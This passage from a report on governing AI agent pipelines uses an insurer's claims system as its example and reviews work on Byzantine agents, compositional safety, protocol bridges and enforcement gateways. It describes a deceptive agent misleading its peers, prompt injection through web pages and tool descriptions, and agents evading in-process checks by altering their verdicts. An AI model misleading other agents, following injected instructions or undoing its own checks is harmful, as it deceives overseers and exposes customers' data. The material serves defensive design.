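where F(p) is the group's accuracy at error rate *p*. In words, R is the average share of the group's original accuracy that survives as the error rate rises from 0 to 1. Resilience generally increased with more agents and more links between them. The arrangement of the links also mattered when their number stayed the same, as did the instructions given to the agents.

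Random answers are a relatively mild fault because they tend to scatter, so the correct answer can win a vote even when many agents fail. Agents that share an underlying model may instead all choose the same wrong answer, and a hostile agent will try to persuade the others.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) appears to address hostility directly. The researchers borrow the idea of a Byzantine fault, in which a component may do anything, including lie. Traditional methods for reaching agreement work only if fewer than a third of the components have such faults. The researchers report that groups of seven AI agents often reached the right answer with six "malicious" members. On questions about which requests are safe to answer, an agent's position in the network mattered a great deal. In a star-shaped network, 94.29% of the agents' final answers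 were correct when the one good agent was at the centre, but only 34.29% were correct when a faulty agent was there.

However, the malicious agents were GPT-3.5-turbo answering as well as it could, while the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. On the mathematics questions, 62.86% of the fully connected group's initial answers were right. The honest agent can account for at most 14.29 points of this, so the supposedly malicious agents were right more than half the time. Each task also had only ten questions, chosen because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly. The experiment shows that weaker models can benefit from working with a stronger one, but it gives almost no evidence about agents that are trying to deceive.

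In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested a method proposed by Zheng and colleagues that gives more weight to confident agents. They used seven agents: four strong, two weak and one adversary that always claimed complete confidence. On 30 commonsense questions in a fully connected network, the adversary misled nearly all the other agents, and accuracy fell from 69.0% before the discussion to 14.3% after it.

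The team's own method has each agent score its neighbours' answers itself, discard some of the lowest-scoring ones and then reconsider. In the same network, accuracy was 69.5% both before and after the discussion, so the method kept the liar from lowering accuracy but did not raise it. The researchers were testing their own method against a rival's on a small set of questions, but the rival's method has a clear weakness, because a component's own report of its reliability is not a check on that component.

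The results also complicate the advice to add more links, which help honest agents correct random mistakes but also let a lying agent reach more of the others. The weighted method did worst in the fully connected network on the commonsense questions, but not on the mathematics questions.

### Following the routes to an action

The experiments suggest that it is more useful to ask whether any unchecked route leads from the ungoverned component to a consequential action than to ask which component is weakest. To apply this path test, the insurer draws an arrow wherever data or commands pass from one component to another, then follows the arrows forward from each ungoverned component. If a route reaches a payment, a disclosure or another outside effect without a proper check, the ungoverned component can limit the whole system for that action.

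A proper check requires a component that the insurer governs, that can refuse, and that has information from a source other than the component it is checking. Without that independent information, a check can fail. In an example from Huang and colleagues, agents that could find a bug in a piece of code missed it once someone added a comment saying the bug had been fixed.

The table applies the test to the pipeline as it stood before the insurer revoked the unapproved assistant's access.

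| Starting point | Route | Outside effect | Check on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage-assessment model | Price tool, decision rule, payment service | Payment | Threshold only, so smaller errors pass |
| Parts catalogue | Price tool, decision rule, payment service | Payment | Threshold only, so smaller errors pass |
| Unapproved assistant | Claims handler, payment service | Payment | The handler, if they read the original file |
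| Unapproved assistant | Directly to its provider | Disclosure of claim files | None |

Whether a check is adequate depends on the error it is supposed to catch. The threshold stops a price of $19,000 for a $900 repair, but not a price of $1,900. To catch the smaller error, the insurer needs another source of information about the cost. The document reader already extracts the claimed amount from the driver's repair estimate, but the decision rule does not use it. The rule could send a claim to staff whenever that amount and the tool's price differ by more than, for instance, 15%.

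The driver has a motive to exaggerate, so the insurer should not trust the estimate alone. But comparing it with the price tool's figure is useful even if neither source is fully trustworthy, because an exaggerated estimate and a faulty tool have different causes and will rarely produce matching figures.

The test is only as reliable as the map it uses, so the insurer had to find the assistant first. Following one route at a time can also miss a violation that results from several steps that are each acceptable on their own.

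### The Drift breach

The August 2025 breach of Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for company websites, shows how much the route matters. Keys stolen in the breach opened the Salesforce accounts of Zscaler and many other Drift customers, which held sales and support records.

Google's threat intelligence group reported that between 8 and 18 August the attackers used the keys to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys that might open other systems. Because the attackers held valid keys, their requests appeared to come from an application the customers had approved, and the thefts did not depend on a flaw in Salesforce itself. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the attackers' keys on 20 August.

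Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was among the victims. It reported that the attackers had taken the text of customer support cases. Customers sometimes paste passwords and other secrets into these cases, so Cloudflare told them to treat anything they had shared there as compromised. It also found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them.

Okta, which sells login software, reported that someone tried to use a stolen Drift key on its Salesforce account but failed because the account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Okta could not have prevented the theft at Drift any more than Cloudflare could, but it had its own check between the stolen key and its data that did not rely on Drift being secure.

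The weakest component limited how well Cloudflare could protect those records, but not how well Okta could. A general rating of Drift's security would not have predicted this difference, because it would have been the same for both companies.

### Powers that combine differently

A system's weakest component can limit the system for one purpose and hardly matter for another. For example, attribution can fail because one record is missing, such as which catalogue the price tool consulted, no matter how thorough the insurer's own logs are.

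Stopping a payment is different, because a single refusal is enough. The insurer can block any payment at the payment service without knowing how the price tool works. Suppose the insurer rates each check by how likely it is to catch a particular error. If one check on a route is much better than the others, that check largely determines how safe the route is. But errors and attackers can take any route, so the least protected route determines how safe the action is. As a rough formula,

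protection of an action = minimum over all routes (best check on each route)

A single route therefore follows the best-shot rule, while the set of routes follows the weakest-link rule. The formula slightly understates protection, since two checks that look for different signs of an error can catch more together than the better one catches alone. The insurer can still conclude from it that a first check on an open route is worth more than a third check on a well-protected one.

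| What the insurer wants to do | What it needs | Effect of the ungoverned price tool |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a wrong payment | A record of every step | One missing record can prevent an explanation |
| Stop a payment | One reliable check on every route | The payment service can still refuse |
| Rely on an earlier test of the whole pipeline | No important change to any step | An unannounced update can make the test out of date |
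| Keep claim data confidential | Protection by everyone who holds a copy | The insurer depends on the tool's owner for whatever it sends |

An overall governability score would hide these differences. If the insurer used the lowest value in the table, it might give up automatic payments even though it could safely stop them. If it used an average, it might promise customers explanations that it cannot give. It would do better to assess each power separately and base the price tool's authority over each action on the powers that matter for that action.

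## How approved components can combine into a forbidden result

An insurer can approve every component separately and still assemble a system that breaks its rules. Suppose it reviews two new tools for its claims department. One reads claim files but cannot contact anyone outside the company, and the other sends messages to garages but cannot open claim files. Both pass because neither can disclose a customer's file on its own. But an agent with access to both can read a file with one tool and send it to a garage with the other.

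In a compositional failure like this one, the whole system commits a violation even though every component passed its own check. The path test can miss such failures because it follows one route at a time, and the harm here depends on two abilities being combined in one place.

### A proof with three capabilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that checking components separately cannot rule out these failures. Spera describes a system as a set of capabilities, such as reading a file, together with rules by which some capabilities produce others. Under each rule, a system that has every capability in a set of preconditions S also gains every capability in a set of results T.

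The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything the system can eventually reach from A. Formally, it is the smallest set C that contains A and satisfies, for every rule (S, T),

if S ⊆ C, then T ⊆ C

A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

The proof needs three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which only f is forbidden, and one rule: {u₁, u₂} → {f}.

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, because the rule also needs u₂. This set is safe.
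- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, because the rule also needs u₁. This set is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}. This set is unsafe.

The union of two safe sets can therefore be unsafe. For the insurer, u₁ is reading claim files, u₂ is messaging garages, and f is sending a claim file to a garage.

The mathematics is elementary, and Spera acknowledges that logicians and security engineers already knew the effect. Attackers have long combined harmless permissions to gain a dangerous one. Spera's follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), reduces the theorem to a single logical rule, "p₁ and p₂ imply q". The theorem still matters in practice because it shows that better tests of single components cannot solve the problem. Both tests in the example already give the right answer.

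### Computing what a combination can reach

The insurer can look for dangerous combinations by computing the closure before it connects anything. Suppose it tries to fix the first problem by limiting the file tool to injury notes, which carry a claim number but no name. A garage that received a note could not tell whose injury it described. Months later, the insurer approves a third tool, which finds the claim number for any number plate. The system now has two rules:

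1. Matching plates to claims and reading injury notes together allow an agent to link drivers to injuries.
2. Linking drivers to injuries and messaging garages together allow it to disclose a driver's injuries.

The insurer permits the link, which its staff need, but forbids the disclosure.

Spera's algorithm gives each rule a counter, which starts at the number of that rule's preconditions, and puts the starting capabilities on a list. It takes one capability at a time from the list and subtracts one from the counter of every rule that needs it. When a counter reaches zero, the algorithm adds to the list any of that rule's results that it has not already reached. It stops when the list is empty.

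| Capability taken from the list | Counter, rule 1 | Counter, rule 2 | Added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2 | 2 | The three tools' capabilities |
| Match plates to claims | 1 | 2 | Nothing |
| Read injury notes | 0 | 2 | Link drivers to injuries |
| Message garages | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| Link drivers to injuries | 0 | 0 | Disclose a driver's injuries |
| Disclose a driver's injuries | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

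The closure contains the forbidden disclosure, so the insurer should not give one agent all three tools. Any two of them would have been safe together, so even a reviewer who checked every pair would have missed the problem.

With n capabilities, m rules and at most k preconditions per rule, the algorithm's running time grows in proportion to n + mk, so the insurer can easily run it again whenever a supplier adds a function.

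Spera also claims, wrongly, that capabilities bring diminishing returns, meaning that a new one never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. In the three-capability example, u₂ adds only itself to an empty set, but it adds both itself and f to a set containing u₁. The paper's guarantee for a method that picks capabilities greedily, one at a time, depends on this claim, so that guarantee is unreliable. The error matters when approving tools, because a reviewer who measures only what a new tool can do alone may greatly underestimate what it adds to the tools already in place.

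### When safety carries over

If a set of capabilities is safe, every smaller set within it is also safe and needs no further review, because a system with fewer capabilities can never satisfy more rules. This does not apply to safeguards. Spera's rules describe what becomes possible when something is present, so they cannot represent a danger that appears when the insurer removes a check from its payment service.

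Safety also carries over when every rule has a single precondition. Anything the combined system can reach then has a chain of steps leading back to one starting capability. That capability came from one of the original sets, which could therefore reach the same result alone. In symbols,

cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B)

In a system like this, following one route at a time misses nothing, as long as the map is complete.

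If some rules have several preconditions, a union is safe exactly when it contains no minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe if it loses any one member. The capabilities of the three tools form such a set. The insurer could list all the minimal unsafe sets in advance and compare each new combination with the list, but the list can become very long. If a forbidden result requires ten steps, and either of two tools can perform each step, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of tools to list. Computing the closure of each combination that somebody proposes is usually easier.

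### How often tools depend on each other

Spera examined 900 multi-tool runs from two public datasets to find out whether joint preconditions are common in practice. Of these runs, 383 (42.6%) had at least one joint dependency. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench G3, which records agents using several online services, and 36.5% in TaskBench DAG, which breaks tasks into steps and supplies a graph of the tools they need.

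For ToolBench, a program labelled a dependency as joint if a result needed several capabilities together and no chain of single preconditions led to it. Two people also labelled a 10% sample by hand. Their agreement on the ToolBench runs was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is a good score, but it measures the two people's agreement with each other, not the program's accuracy. Spera concedes that the program may systematically count too many dependencies or too few. The TaskBench labels came from the dataset's own graphs.

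The figure also counts joint dependencies whether or not they cause safety failures. For example, a travel assistant that needs both flight and hotel prices before it can compare packages has a harmless joint dependency. The result therefore suggests that the condition behind the theorem is common, but it is not an estimate of how often approved tools combine into something forbidden.

There are other reasons for caution. Results for two further datasets were still pending. In a follow-up, Spera attributes the same 42.6% to sessions in a telecoms deployment, which conflicts with the datasets in the original paper. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and the original paper lists a provisional patent on the method.

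### Components with unknown capabilities

To compute the closure, the insurer needs a list of each component's capabilities. It can write one for its own document reader, but not for the repair-price tool. The tool's description mentions only prices, which is weak evidence that the tool can do nothing else. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) examined several protocols for connecting agents and tools and found that none cryptographically binds a component to the capabilities it declares. Even a genuine declaration may omit some capabilities.

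The safe assumption is that an ungoverned component can do everything its connections permit. If the system is safe when the price tool has every capability its connections allow, the result about smaller sets implies that it is also safe with whatever smaller set the tool really has.

| Component | Stated function | What the insurer should assume it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Damage-assessment model | Lists damaged parts and their severity | Keep or share the photographs; return any list |
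| Repair-price tool | Returns a price | Keep or share the parts list; contact other services; return any price |
| Unapproved assistant, before the insurer revoked its access | Summarises claim files | Keep or share every file in the folder; return any summary |

The disadvantage is false alarms, because a tool that might contact anyone will appear in many forbidden combinations that its owner would never create. The insurer can reduce these false alarms by restricting the tool's connections, which replaces a guess about the supplier with a limit the insurer controls.

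Assuming the worst about capabilities does not help if the insurer has overlooked a rule. If nobody realises that a number plate and a claim number together identify an injured driver, rule 1 will be missing, and the algorithm will report that the three tools are safe.

### Policies that no single step can check

Spera's follow-up shows that the closure method also cannot express thresholds or arithmetic, both of which are common in insurers' policies. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) studies workflows in which every step obeys its own policy but the workflow as a whole breaks a wider one. The paper describes four types and takes most of its examples from underwriting, in which an insurer decides whether to offer cover.

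**Threshold laundering** occurs when a check comes before the quantity it tests has finished changing. It can happen unintentionally. In an example from Kurady and colleagues, an insurer must refer an applicant to a manager if losses over the past five years exceed $250,000.

| Step | Losses on file | Check at this step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the first loss record | $210,000 | Did the agent read it correctly? | Pass |
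| Apply the referral rule | $210,000 | Is the total within $250,000? | Pass |
| Read a later document with a $75,000 claim | $285,000 | Did the agent read it correctly, and is the claim recent enough to count? | Pass |
| Issue an automatic quote | $285,000 | None | Policy broken |

The applicant is $35,000 over the limit, and no manager sees the case. Only the referral step applies the rule, and it doesn't have the final total because the new claim arrives at a later step. Making either step more accurate would not get the case to a manager.

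The obvious repair is to apply the rule last. Kurady and colleagues object that this does not work in general, because a workflow may check several quantities that become final at different times. Their objection is weaker than it first appears, because a check immediately before the quote would happen after all the quantities are final. But that check would need totals and rules from many earlier steps, which would make it the check on the whole case that Kurady and colleagues recommend.

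In a **cumulative sum violation**, nothing checks the total. Suppose a purchasing agent is allowed to spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day. It makes three purchases of $90, and each one passes, but together they come to $270. To prevent this, somebody has to keep a running total and know which transactions belong together. An insurer that adds up payments for each customer will still undercount when one customer has two accounts.

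**Authority creep** occurs when the steps that prepare a case end up determining who decides it. Suppose an insurer escalates any application with at least three significant problems, and one component finds four. Other components then correct an address, remove a duplicate loss and classify a difference in floor area as too small to matter. Only one problem remains, so the application is not escalated, although any one of these changes alone would have left three.

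Kurady and colleagues count only judgement calls as authority creep, not corrections of genuine errors. Their own example is doubtful by that standard, because if the address and the duplicate were genuine errors, only two problems remained and the policy did not require escalation.

In the claims pipeline, the damage-assessment model might leave out a borderline scratch, and the price tool might choose the cheaper of two suitable parts. Together, these choices could bring the price below the insurer's $2,000 threshold, even if neither would have done so alone. The decision rule would then approve the claim without sending it to staff. Two outside companies would have influenced which claims a person reviews, though the insurer never gave them that authority.

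**Context collapse** happens when a series of accurate summaries loses the facts that a decision depends on. In the example, an application contains five facts that together support referral, including a $180,000 loss still under investigation. Each summary is close enough to the previous version to pass its check, but one keeps the loss and drops the words "under investigation". The underwriter receives only one of the five facts and approves the application. This review meets the policy's requirement, even though the file now supports approval instead of referral.

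Kurady and colleagues cite a study of AI-compressed financial documents in which the share of facts that set the context fell from 25% to 9% after one round of compression. The claims handler who relied on the unapproved assistant's summaries ran a similar risk of missing context.

Each type of violation needs a different repair:

| Type | Repair proposed by Kurady and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Threshold laundering | Repeat the existing check on the final total |
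| Cumulative sum violation | Add a check on the running total |
| Authority creep | Recalculate the count from the original evidence |
| Context collapse | Work out the decision again from the original submission |

All four repairs depend on a monitor that can see the whole trace, including the original evidence. If a component deletes the evidence it sets aside, nobody can later recover the correct count. This is a particular problem with ungoverned components. The insurer still has the photographs, so it can check them again for a missing scratch, but it never receives the list of parts that the price tool considered and rejected.

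The four types are a useful checklist, but they rest on constructed examples. Kurady and colleagues do not measure how common the violations are or report any test of the detector they propose. Three of the four authors list runctrl.ai addresses and appear to work for a vendor, which may have a commercial interest in this kind of monitoring.

### Failures between protocols

Components from different organisations may use different protocols. MCP connects a model to its tools, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate a task to another. A system that uses both needs a software bridge to carry information between them, and a property that holds within each protocol can fail at that bridge.

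Zheng and Zhang tested this by describing each protocol in TLA+, a language for specifying the states a system can be in and the steps it can take. A program called a model checker then explored the possible sequences of steps, including an attacker's, in a small version of the system. If a sequence broke a security property, such as the rule that an agent must never delegate more authority than it has, the program returned that sequence. They then joined pairs of protocol descriptions with a bridge and checked whether the properties still held.

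In their preliminary findings, 20 of 21 properties failed across five combinations, and none of these failures was visible in either protocol alone. Three patterns stood out:

- A weakness in one protocol causes a failure in the other. For example, unchecked text from a tool crosses the bridge and leads an agent to pass on more authority than it received.
- One tool server forwards requests to another, so the client ends up trusting a server it has never seen.
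- An action that needs a person's consent under one protocol travels through another that has no consent step.

The last pattern could easily affect the insurer. Suppose its own software requires staff approval before any tool orders parts, but the third party connects its price tool to a parts supplier's agent through A2A. The price tool could then send that agent an order without any request reaching the insurer's staff. Zheng and Zhang found that neither protocol's audit trail covers what happens on a bridge, so the insurer might not find a record of the order afterwards.

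A failure in these models means that the specifications permit a harmful sequence, not that it has happened in a real product. The researchers chose the properties, and some go beyond the protocols' stated guarantees. The models had only two or three agents and two capabilities, so a pass does not prove that a larger system is safe, although a failure is still a valid counterexample.

A later, larger study by the same two researchers and three others found a lower failure rate. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 security requirements across eight combinations, and 30 failed. The researchers caution against treating the results as estimates of how common such failures are.

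This study also lists each bridge's rights, such as reading files or using the network, which makes the connection to Spera's theorem clear. In its main example, one tool server fetches web pages and another reads local files. Hidden instructions on a web page lead an agent to read a private file and send it to an outsider. Both servers work as designed, and the disclosure requires both rights, so removing either right prevents it. The study covers only pairs of protocols, but the insurer's three tools show that a group of three can be unsafe even when every pair is safe.

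Some of these results may soon be out of date, because both studies examined versions of MCP from before 2026 and A2A is changing too. *A2ABreak* (2026) identified eleven weaknesses in A2A alone, and A2A's maintainers are working with the researchers on the two most severe. But fixing each protocol separately will not settle who has to check what crosses a bridge. Zheng and colleagues found that none of the protocols they studied assigns that job.

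## Limiting what an ungoverned component can do

An organisation that cannot inspect or change a component can still withhold the access it would need to act. The insurer does not know how the repair-price tool works, but the tool has no access to the payment service, so a fault in the tool cannot send money directly. Because this control applies where an output would become an action, it doesn't depend on understanding the component or on the component staying the same.

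### The reference monitor

The idea dates from 1972, when a panel advising the US Air Force on computer security described the reference monitor. Each time a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that program may do. The panel set three requirements:

- The monitor checks every access.
- No program can tamper with the monitor.
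- The monitor is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

An attacker will look for any access that skips the monitor, and a monitor that a program can alter provides no protection. Without the third requirement, nobody could know whether the first two held. The panel faulted one commercial operating system of the time on all three counts. Its software had at least 200,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

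The monitor belongs to the trusted base, the set of components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, but the component it monitors does not. If the payment service correctly refuses every automatic payment above $2,000, the insurer can guarantee that limit whatever the price tool does. To do so, it has to verify a short piece of its own code and the systems that code runs on, which is far easier than verifying another company's software.

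### One call through a gateway

A gateway applies the same idea to calls between components. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, describes one for AI agents that manage computing infrastructure, and most of its functions suit the claims pipeline too. Suppose the damage-assessment model has listed a front bumper and a left headlamp, and the pipeline now needs a price for them. The call passes through six steps:

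1. Identity: the pipeline presents a token, and the gateway confirms that the call comes from the pipeline and not from some other program on the network.
2. Permission: the gateway looks up which functions the pipeline may use. Only the pricing function is on the list, so the pipeline could not call a new function for ordering parts. The gateway also compares a hash of the tool's description with the hash it stored at approval, and blocks the tool if they differ.
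3. Arguments: the call may contain part codes and a car model. The gateway rejects it if it also contains a name, a number plate or an injury note.
4. Forwarding: the gateway adds the insurer's key for the price tool, which the pipeline never sees, and sends the call to one fixed address.
5. Response: the answer must be a single amount between, for example, $20 and $20,000. The gateway discards any accompanying text, which an agent might mistake for an instruction, and labels the price as outside data.
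6. Record: the gateway stores the caller, the arguments, its decision and the answer, together with a reference to the claim.

A list of permitted functions would not be enough without the argument check. In an example from Podala Narasimha, an agent is allowed to change how many copies of a service are running. The same function can raise the number from three to five, which is routine, or set it to zero, which shuts the service down. Similarly, the insurer's payment service exists to make payments, so the danger lies in the amount and the recipient.

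A pipeline could also pay a driver twice if it loses a reply and retries. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a gateway that prevents this by giving each task a key and refusing to carry out the same action twice under that key.

The gateway can do more than allow or refuse a call. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six other responses: pause the action, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back an action already taken. Rolling back is the least dependable of these for an insurer, because a driver may already have spent the money. When a person approves a call, Podala Narasimha's gateway gives the approval an expiry time and ties it to the exact function and arguments, so nobody could use the approval for a $900 payment to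 send $1,900.

None of the six steps would catch a price of $1,900 for a $900 repair, because that price has the right format and falls within the range. The insurer still needs to compare the price with the driver's estimate.

### Isolation, credentials and spending limits

A gateway works only if the component has no other way to act, so engineers also isolate the component in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what it can reach. Ordinary containers, the usual way to separate programs on a server, share the operating system's core, called the kernel. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let a program escape. Podala Narasimha recommends stronger barriers for AI-written code. One is gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. Another is Kata Containers, which gives each workload a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

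If the insurer replaced the hosted damage-assessment model with an open-weight model on its own machines, the new model might contain a backdoor that leaks data. In a sandbox with no network connection and no stored passwords, it would have nowhere to send the photographs. It could still return a wrong list of parts or hide a little information in the list.

Credentials need limits too. The keys stolen from Drift were valuable because they opened customers' Salesforce accounts from outside. If a key gives access to only one claim and expires after ten minutes, a thief gains little from it. Podala Narasimha would also keep keys out of the text an agent works with, because the agent cannot reveal a key it has never seen.

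When one party acts for another, Tallam proposes that authority should only ever shrink. If C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ are the permissions of each person or agent in the chain, the last agent's authority is

A = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

counting only permissions that have not expired. If a claims handler shared an assistant with a colleague who may not see injury claims, the intersection would leave those claims out. The rule guards against what security engineers call the confused deputy, a program with real authority that uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

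Spending limits cap the damage when the other checks fail. With a limit of $50,000 a day on automatic payments, a faulty update to the price tool could cost the insurer at most $50,000 before the payments stopped and staff investigated. Podala Narasimha adds a circuit breaker, which halts an agent after repeated failures or refusals, and treats runaway loops as the most likely harm in practice because they don't require an attacker.

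The last measure is to block all network traffic by default and allow only a short list of addresses. In the claims pipeline, the insurer's programs could reach the gateway, and only the gateway could reach the price tool. The list should use domain names as well as IP addresses, because outside services often change their IP addresses.

Engineers should also repeat the most important checks outside the gateway. Podala Narasimha's design enforces some of the same rules in the server that controls the computing cluster, so that server would still block an agent that broke those rules after using a stolen token to evade the gateway. Similarly, the insurer's payment service should apply its own limit rather than rely on the gateway's.

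These measures don't all have to be perfect. According to a rule of thumb that Podala Narasimha credits to the programmer Simon Willison and to Meta, serious harm usually requires three things in one session: untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful functions, and a way to communicate with outsiders or change something. This is an informal version of a minimal unsafe set, so removing any one of the three prevents most of the harm. The insurer can rarely remove untrusted input, because drivers write the claims, but it can often remove the third.

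### How a gateway loses coverage

A gateway has no effect on actions that go around it. The table lists common ways this happens.

| Gap | Example at the insurer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | A developer's test script calls the price tool without the gateway | Block outgoing traffic from everything except the gateway |
| Code execution | An agent that may run code writes its own web request | Run the code in a sandbox without a network connection |
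| Check inside the agent's program | The agent's code skips the check or overwrites its verdict | Run the gateway as a separate program with higher privileges |
| General-purpose tool | An agent puts claim data into a web address and opens it in a permitted browser | Limit which addresses the browser can open |
| Access granted elsewhere | An employee's app holds its own key to the claims folder | Review and revoke keys |
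| Change after the check | Someone replaces a file after the gateway has approved it | Pass on the content that the gateway checked, not the file's name |
| Tool descriptions | A hostile description influences an agent before it makes any call | Review descriptions and block changed ones |
| Onward calls | The price tool contacts a parts supplier | None on the insurer's side |

Checks inside the agent's own program are especially weak. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) shows three ways around them that need no software flaw: the agent's code can leave out the safety library, replace one of its functions, or change "refused" to "allowed" after the check. The library and the agent run with the same privileges, so the agent can undo whatever the library does, which breaks the second requirement from 1972.

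Tool descriptions are a newer problem. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, surveyed research on where agent systems fail to keep parts separate. They point out that a model reads a tool's description before using the tool, so hostile wording can affect which tool it chooses. A gateway that inspects only calls will let the resulting call through because the call itself is permitted.

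### Measured coverage and cost

Son built a gateway into the kernel of an experimental operating system and listed 59 paths by which an agent could reach the rest of the system. Ten needed no check because they only read descriptive information or used no protected resource. The gateway checked 43 of the other 49, or 88%. The remaining six, which included fetching data and sending messages, had no check yet. An earlier version of the paper reported complete coverage of 123 paths, but Son withdrew that figure after building a tool that listed the paths one by one. A company that believes its own gateway covers every path should probably list them and check each one too.

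Son also tested how well the gateway recognised dangerous calls on 101 examples, 37 of them dangerous. Most of the gateway's layers apply fixed rules, and one uses a language model to judge whether a call is harmful.

| Version | Dangerous calls stopped | Time per call |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 10 of 37 | About 11 microseconds |
| Rules and language model | 30 of 37 | About 358 milliseconds |

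The full version also blocked 9 of the 64 harmless calls. It missed a command that hid all the files in a website's folder by renaming them, because the command looked like ordinary tidying. Son wrote and labelled the examples, so the exact scores may not carry over to other systems.

The model adds little delay to a car claim that involves a handful of calls. For an agent that makes 1,000 calls, it adds about six minutes, while the rules add about a hundredth of a second. The model also enlarges the trusted base. This gateway depends on a kernel of roughly 194,000 lines of code and on a language model that nobody can verify, so it falls well short of the third requirement from 1972.

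Rules did badly in this test because the agents could make open-ended requests, such as operating system commands, and harmful requests of this kind can look like harmless ones. A call to the price tool contains only part codes and a car model, so simple rules can describe nearly everything it should contain. The insurer will usually gain more from narrowing a function than from adding a more sophisticated judge to assess how agents use a broad one.

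Pan and Hou report results from a commercial platform for managing chains of shops and similar businesses. Their system sends about 55% of tasks, mainly simple queries, straight to the gateway and reserves its full set of AI reviewers for the riskiest 15%. This cut delay by 46.8% and the cost of running the models by 58.2% compared with a full review of every task. Risky actions went wrong without review in 0.5% of cases, which they describe as matching the safety of full review. The comparison shows how a company can spend less on review, but not how much harm the gateway itself prevents, because it includes no version without a gateway.

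Tallam found that policy decisions took single-digit microseconds but has not yet tested the whole design with a live agent. Even fewer figures are available for isolation. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements, only that gVisor slows programs that use the kernel heavily and that Microsoft warns that filtering by name slows down above about 1,000 requests per second per workload.

Everyone who took measurements was testing a system they had designed. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 papers on the security of agents and related engineering, 37 of them preprints, and found the research fairly mature in describing attacks but weak on controls for deployed systems and on revoking an agent's abilities. A company can be fairly confident that rule-based checks add little overhead, since results from several systems agree, but it has much less evidence about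 how many incidents the checks would prevent.

### The two-boundary model

McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, offers a general way to think about gaps in coverage. The expressiveness boundary encloses every effect that a system can produce, and the governance boundary encloses every effect that the organisation's rules cover. Different teams usually draw the two boundaries at different times, so they rarely match. If E is the set of possible effects and G is the set of covered effects, there are three regions:

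| Region | Meaning | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| E ∩ G | Possible and covered | Automatic payments, which the payment service limits |
| E \ G | Possible but not covered | An unapproved app copying claim files |
| G \ E | Covered but not possible | A rule about emails from the price tool, which cannot send email |

McCann calls the uncovered effects "risk" and the rules about impossible effects "theater", because such rules can make an organisation feel safer than it is. Such rules can have other uses, such as preparing for a function that a supplier plans to add. A company that responds to every incident with another filter may extend G without covering all of E.

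The proposed solution, which McCann calls coterminous governance, is to make the two sets identical. Programs could calculate but would have no commands that act on the outside world. To cause an effect, a program would produce a structured description of it, such as "pay $900 to this account", and a single boundary would check the description and either carry it out or reject it. Databases already work somewhat like this, since a program submits a query and the database runs it. The definition also requires that programs can still perform all the computations the system is meant for, because otherwise a system that could do nothing would satisfy it.

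McCann supports the case for complete coverage with a calculation. If each action has a 1% chance of taking an uncovered path, the probability that at least one of 100 actions does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This treats the choice of path as random, but it rarely is. The claims pipeline uses the same few paths every time, so if the gateway covers them, routine claims never reach a gap. But an attacker who knows about a gap will use it on the first attempt.

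The design seems to add little delay. In 50 runs, a governed operation took a median of 0.23 milliseconds and an ungoverned one took 0.24, although the averages were 0.32 and 0.26. A bigger drawback is that developers would have to rebuild most existing agent software, because it mixes calculation with action. And as McCann acknowledges, a system built this way will enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one.

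Computer-checked proofs support the central result, but McCann's *Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution* (2026) specifies that it holds within a formal model whose governed part excludes any unchecked input or output. The proofs therefore show that programs written in the model cannot avoid the boundary, though not that a real company runs only such programs. The insurer would still have to find the developer's script and the employee's app, and it could not rebuild the price tool at all. In practice, coterminous governance is a strict form of the 1972 requirement to check every access, and the model is mainly useful for showing people where to look for gaps.

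### Rice's theorem and what a monitor can refuse

McCann also argues that other approaches must fail, using Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has it. Never breaking a given policy is such a property, so no tool can decide it for every program in a general-purpose language.

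That much is correct. McCann also says that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will violate a policy, but this is true only of a monitor that has to predict the action. A monitor in front of the payment service can wait until the program orders a payment and then compare the amount with the limit.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what monitors of this kind can do. The monitor watches a program's steps and stops it just before a forbidden one. Let σ be a run of the program, meaning a sequence of steps, and let p(σ) be true if the run is acceptable. A monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions. First, it must judge each run separately, so that a system complies exactly when p(σ) is true for all its runs. Second, no later step can repair a violation:

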